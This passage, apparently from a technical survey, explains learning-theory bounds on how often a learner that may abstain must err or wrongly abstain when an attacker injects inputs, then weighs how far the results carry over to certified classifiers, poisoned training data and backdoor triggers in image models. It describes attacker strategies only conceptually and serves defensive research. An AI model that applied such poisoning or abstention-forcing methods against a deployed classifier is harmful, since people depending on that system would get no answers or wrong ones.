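A different line of theory proves a limit on abstentions on genuine inputs, even if the attacker can submit unlimited inputs. Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty introduced the model in 2023. In *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, Heinzler (2025) explains the model and corrects inaccuracies in the original proofs.

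An unknown rule assigns one of two labels to every input, and the learner knows only that the rule belongs to a certain class of rules. The learner then faces T rounds:

1. The attacker decides whether to inject an input of its choice. If it does not, nature draws a genuine input at random from a fixed distribution.
2. The learner sees the input and either predicts a label or abstains.
3. The learner sees the correct label, whether or not the input was genuine.

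A wrong prediction always counts as an error, but an abstention counts only if the input was genuine. Injected inputs are not marked for the learner, so, as Heinzler points out, it cannot calculate its own abstention error.

Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and its label depends on whether it lies below an unknown threshold. If the learner had to answer every time, an attacker could keep submitting the midpoint of the range where the threshold might still lie, and the learner would have to guess on every round. If the learner can abstain, it can do so inside that range and answer outside it. It then never makes a mistake, and it is not penalized for abstaining on the injected midpoints.

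Genuine inputs rarely fall in the uncertain range. The nth genuine input falls there only if it is closer to the threshold than every earlier genuine input on its side, which happens with probability at most 2/n. Over a million genuine inputs, the learner would wrongly abstain about 28 times on average. The attacker's inputs can only narrow the range.

### The 2026 bounds

Other classes of rules are harder. Their complexity is usually measured by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1. Combined error is the number of wrong predictions plus the number of wrongful abstentions. If the learner knows the distribution of genuine inputs, an algorithm from earlier work has a combined error that grows only as v² log T, where v is the VC dimension.

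Without that knowledge, the error can be much larger. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) construct a class with VC dimension 1 for which every learner has an expected combined error of order √T. Each rule in the class is a root-to-leaf path in a tree, and the inputs on that path have positive labels.

With a million rounds, the attacker divides the stream into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. In each block, the inputs are random children of one node on the path, and only one of about 1,000 children is also on the path. One block, chosen at random, contains genuine inputs, and the other 999 contain injected inputs that look the same. An abstention therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrongful. Predicting a negative label has a similar chance of being wrong until the positive child appears, and finding that child does not help in later blocks.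 The constants in the proof sketch give an expected combined error of at least about 370.

That is a tiny share of a million rounds, but this stream has only 1,000 genuine inputs, so a learner that always abstained would have a combined error of 1,000.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, separate the two kinds of error. For a certain class with VC dimension 1 and any β between 0 and 1, they prove that every learner faces some attacker who forces at least one of these on average:

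- T^β/32 wrong predictions
- T^(1−β)/2 wrongful abstentions

The table gives the values for a million rounds.

| β | Wrong predictions | Wrongful abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 15,811 |
| 0.50 | 31 | 500 |
| 0.75 | 988 | 16 |

A learner that keeps its expected number of wrong predictions below 31 must therefore wrongly abstain at least 500 times against some attacker. If it keeps that expected number below about one, it must wrongly abstain more than 15,000 times.

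For classes with VC dimension 1, an algorithm by Goel and colleagues comes close to these limits. Over T rounds, it makes at most 2T^β wrong predictions and T^(1−β) log T wrongful abstentions on average. With β = 0.5 and a million rounds, that is 2,000 wrong predictions and about 13,800 wrongful abstentions, or 1.4% of all rounds. But an attacker can weaken this guarantee by injecting many inputs. If it injects more than about 98.6% of them, fewer than 13,800 are genuine, and the learner can abstain on all of those without exceeding the bound.

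Two newer algorithms cover richer classes. Edelman and Goel's learner keeps a score of how much uncertainty remains. For each new input, it calculates how far the score would fall under each label. If one label would cause a large fall, the learner predicts the other. A wrong prediction then lowers the score a lot, which limits the number of mistakes. If neither label would cause a large fall, the learner abstains.

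Yu and Blanchard's algorithm, AbstainBoost, combines many weak learners and works for every class with a finite VC dimension, but its general guarantee requires an oblivious attacker, who fixes all the injected inputs in advance. An adaptive attacker, who reacts to the learner's earlier answers, is more realistic. The next table summarises the results, omitting constants and, in the third and fifth rows, logarithmic factors.

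| Setting | Wrong predictions | Wrongful abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Known distribution, VC dimension v | Combined: v² log T | Combined: v² log T |
| Unknown distribution, hardest class with VC dimension 1 | Combined: at least √T | Combined: at least √T |
| Unknown distribution, straight-line boundaries in a plane | Combined: T^(2/3) | Combined: T^(2/3) |
| Unknown distribution, VC dimension v, oblivious attacker | T^(3β) | v² (log T)^(5/3) T^(1−β) |
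| Unknown distribution, linear classifiers of k numbers, adaptive attacker | T^(3β) | k^4.67 T^(1−β) |

In the last two rows, β can be at most 1/3. With β = 1/4, both errors grow as T^(3/4), so their share of the rounds shrinks towards zero as T grows. Yu and Blanchard leave open whether any algorithm can achieve this against adaptive attackers for every class with a finite VC dimension.

The stream may have to be very long before the fourth row's bound on wrongful abstentions falls below the number of inputs. With a VC dimension of 1, a hidden constant of 1 and β = 1/4, the bound is about 2.5 million for a stream of one million inputs, and it falls below the stream's length only at around a billion inputs. With a VC dimension of 10, that takes about 10^19 inputs.

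### How far these results carry over to certified classifiers

The sequential model does not count the forced abstentions that matter most in a degradation attack. If someone puts a sticker on a road sign, the altered image counts as injected, so the learner can abstain on it without penalty, even though passing drivers get no answer. The model also leaves out the time reviewers spend on injected inputs. The bounds limit only how often a learner abstains on a genuine, unaltered input because injected ones have left it uncertain.

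A better model of degradation attacks would let the attacker alter a genuine input by up to d and would still count the resulting abstention as an error. Neither of the 2026 models includes such alterations to inputs.

The classes of rules are also far simpler than neural networks. For a linear classifier that uses the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, the factor k^4.67 is about 2 × 10^16. With β = 1/4, the bound would be smaller than the number of inputs only after more than 10^65 inputs. The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of weights. The existing proofs are therefore uninformative for such models, though a practical learner might do much better than its proven bound.

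The learner also gets more information than most deployed systems, because it sees the correct label after every round, as it might if a reviewer checked every case. Yu and Blanchard prove similar results for a learner that sees the label only when it makes a prediction. In practice, an operator may have labels only for the cases where the system abstained and a reviewer took over.

The main results assume that some rule in the class fits every label. Heinzler relaxes this assumption for threshold rules by allowing random errors in the labels. The learner can then no longer rule out a threshold because of a single label, so it has to decide how much evidence is enough.

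### What a guarantee against poisoning would require

The sequential results already allow a mild form of poisoning, because the learner trains on the injected inputs, although their labels are correct rather than random as in the backdoor attack. Edelman and Goel note that earlier work proved that straight-line boundaries in a plane cannot be learned robustly when an attacker adds correctly labelled examples and the learner must always answer. That attack uses many examples to cause a mistake on one chosen input. In the sequential model, it does little harm to the total if the learner handles the added examples safely.

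If a model stops learning before deployment, its developer may not need a guarantee about training, because they can measure the finished model's certified accuracy at r + d on a trusted test set. If poisoning has shrunk the certificates for ships, the guaranteed answer rate for ships will be low but still valid for that model. The developer should calculate the rate for each class, since an average could hide a low rate in one class.

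A guarantee made before training would have to hold for every model that the attacker could produce. Let R(D′, x) be the radius that the run-time certifier finds for a clean input x when the developer trains on D′. The condition is

R(D′, x) ≥ r + d for every permitted training set D′.

Certified defences that protect only the predicted label do not prove a limit on how often a system is forced to abstain. Even protecting the label within a distance of r + d may not be enough, because an incomplete run-time certifier can find a smaller radius than the true one. For a smoothed classifier, the guarantee has to cover the vote share. With σ = 1 and r = d = 1, the share must stay above about 97.7%. If the share is 99.5% with clean training data, the guarantee must therefore show that poisoning lowers it by less than about 1.8 percentage points.

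If the live system also requires a certificate against m changes to the training data, and the attacker has already made m changes, the 2ε rule applies again. The system is guaranteed to answer only if a certificate based on the clean data would have covered 2m changes.

Backdoors need a further condition, because a trigger can be much larger than d and will not appear in the test set. The run-time certifier would also have to find a radius of at least r on the triggered input, for every permitted training set and every permitted trigger. No system can meet this condition if the trigger may cover the whole image. Even if the trigger is limited to a 4 × 4 square, as in the MNIST experiments, it can go in 625 positions, with any combination of 16 pixel values in each. No published method appears to guarantee an answer rate when the training data may be poisoned, the input may contain such a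 trigger, and the system uses a run-time check.
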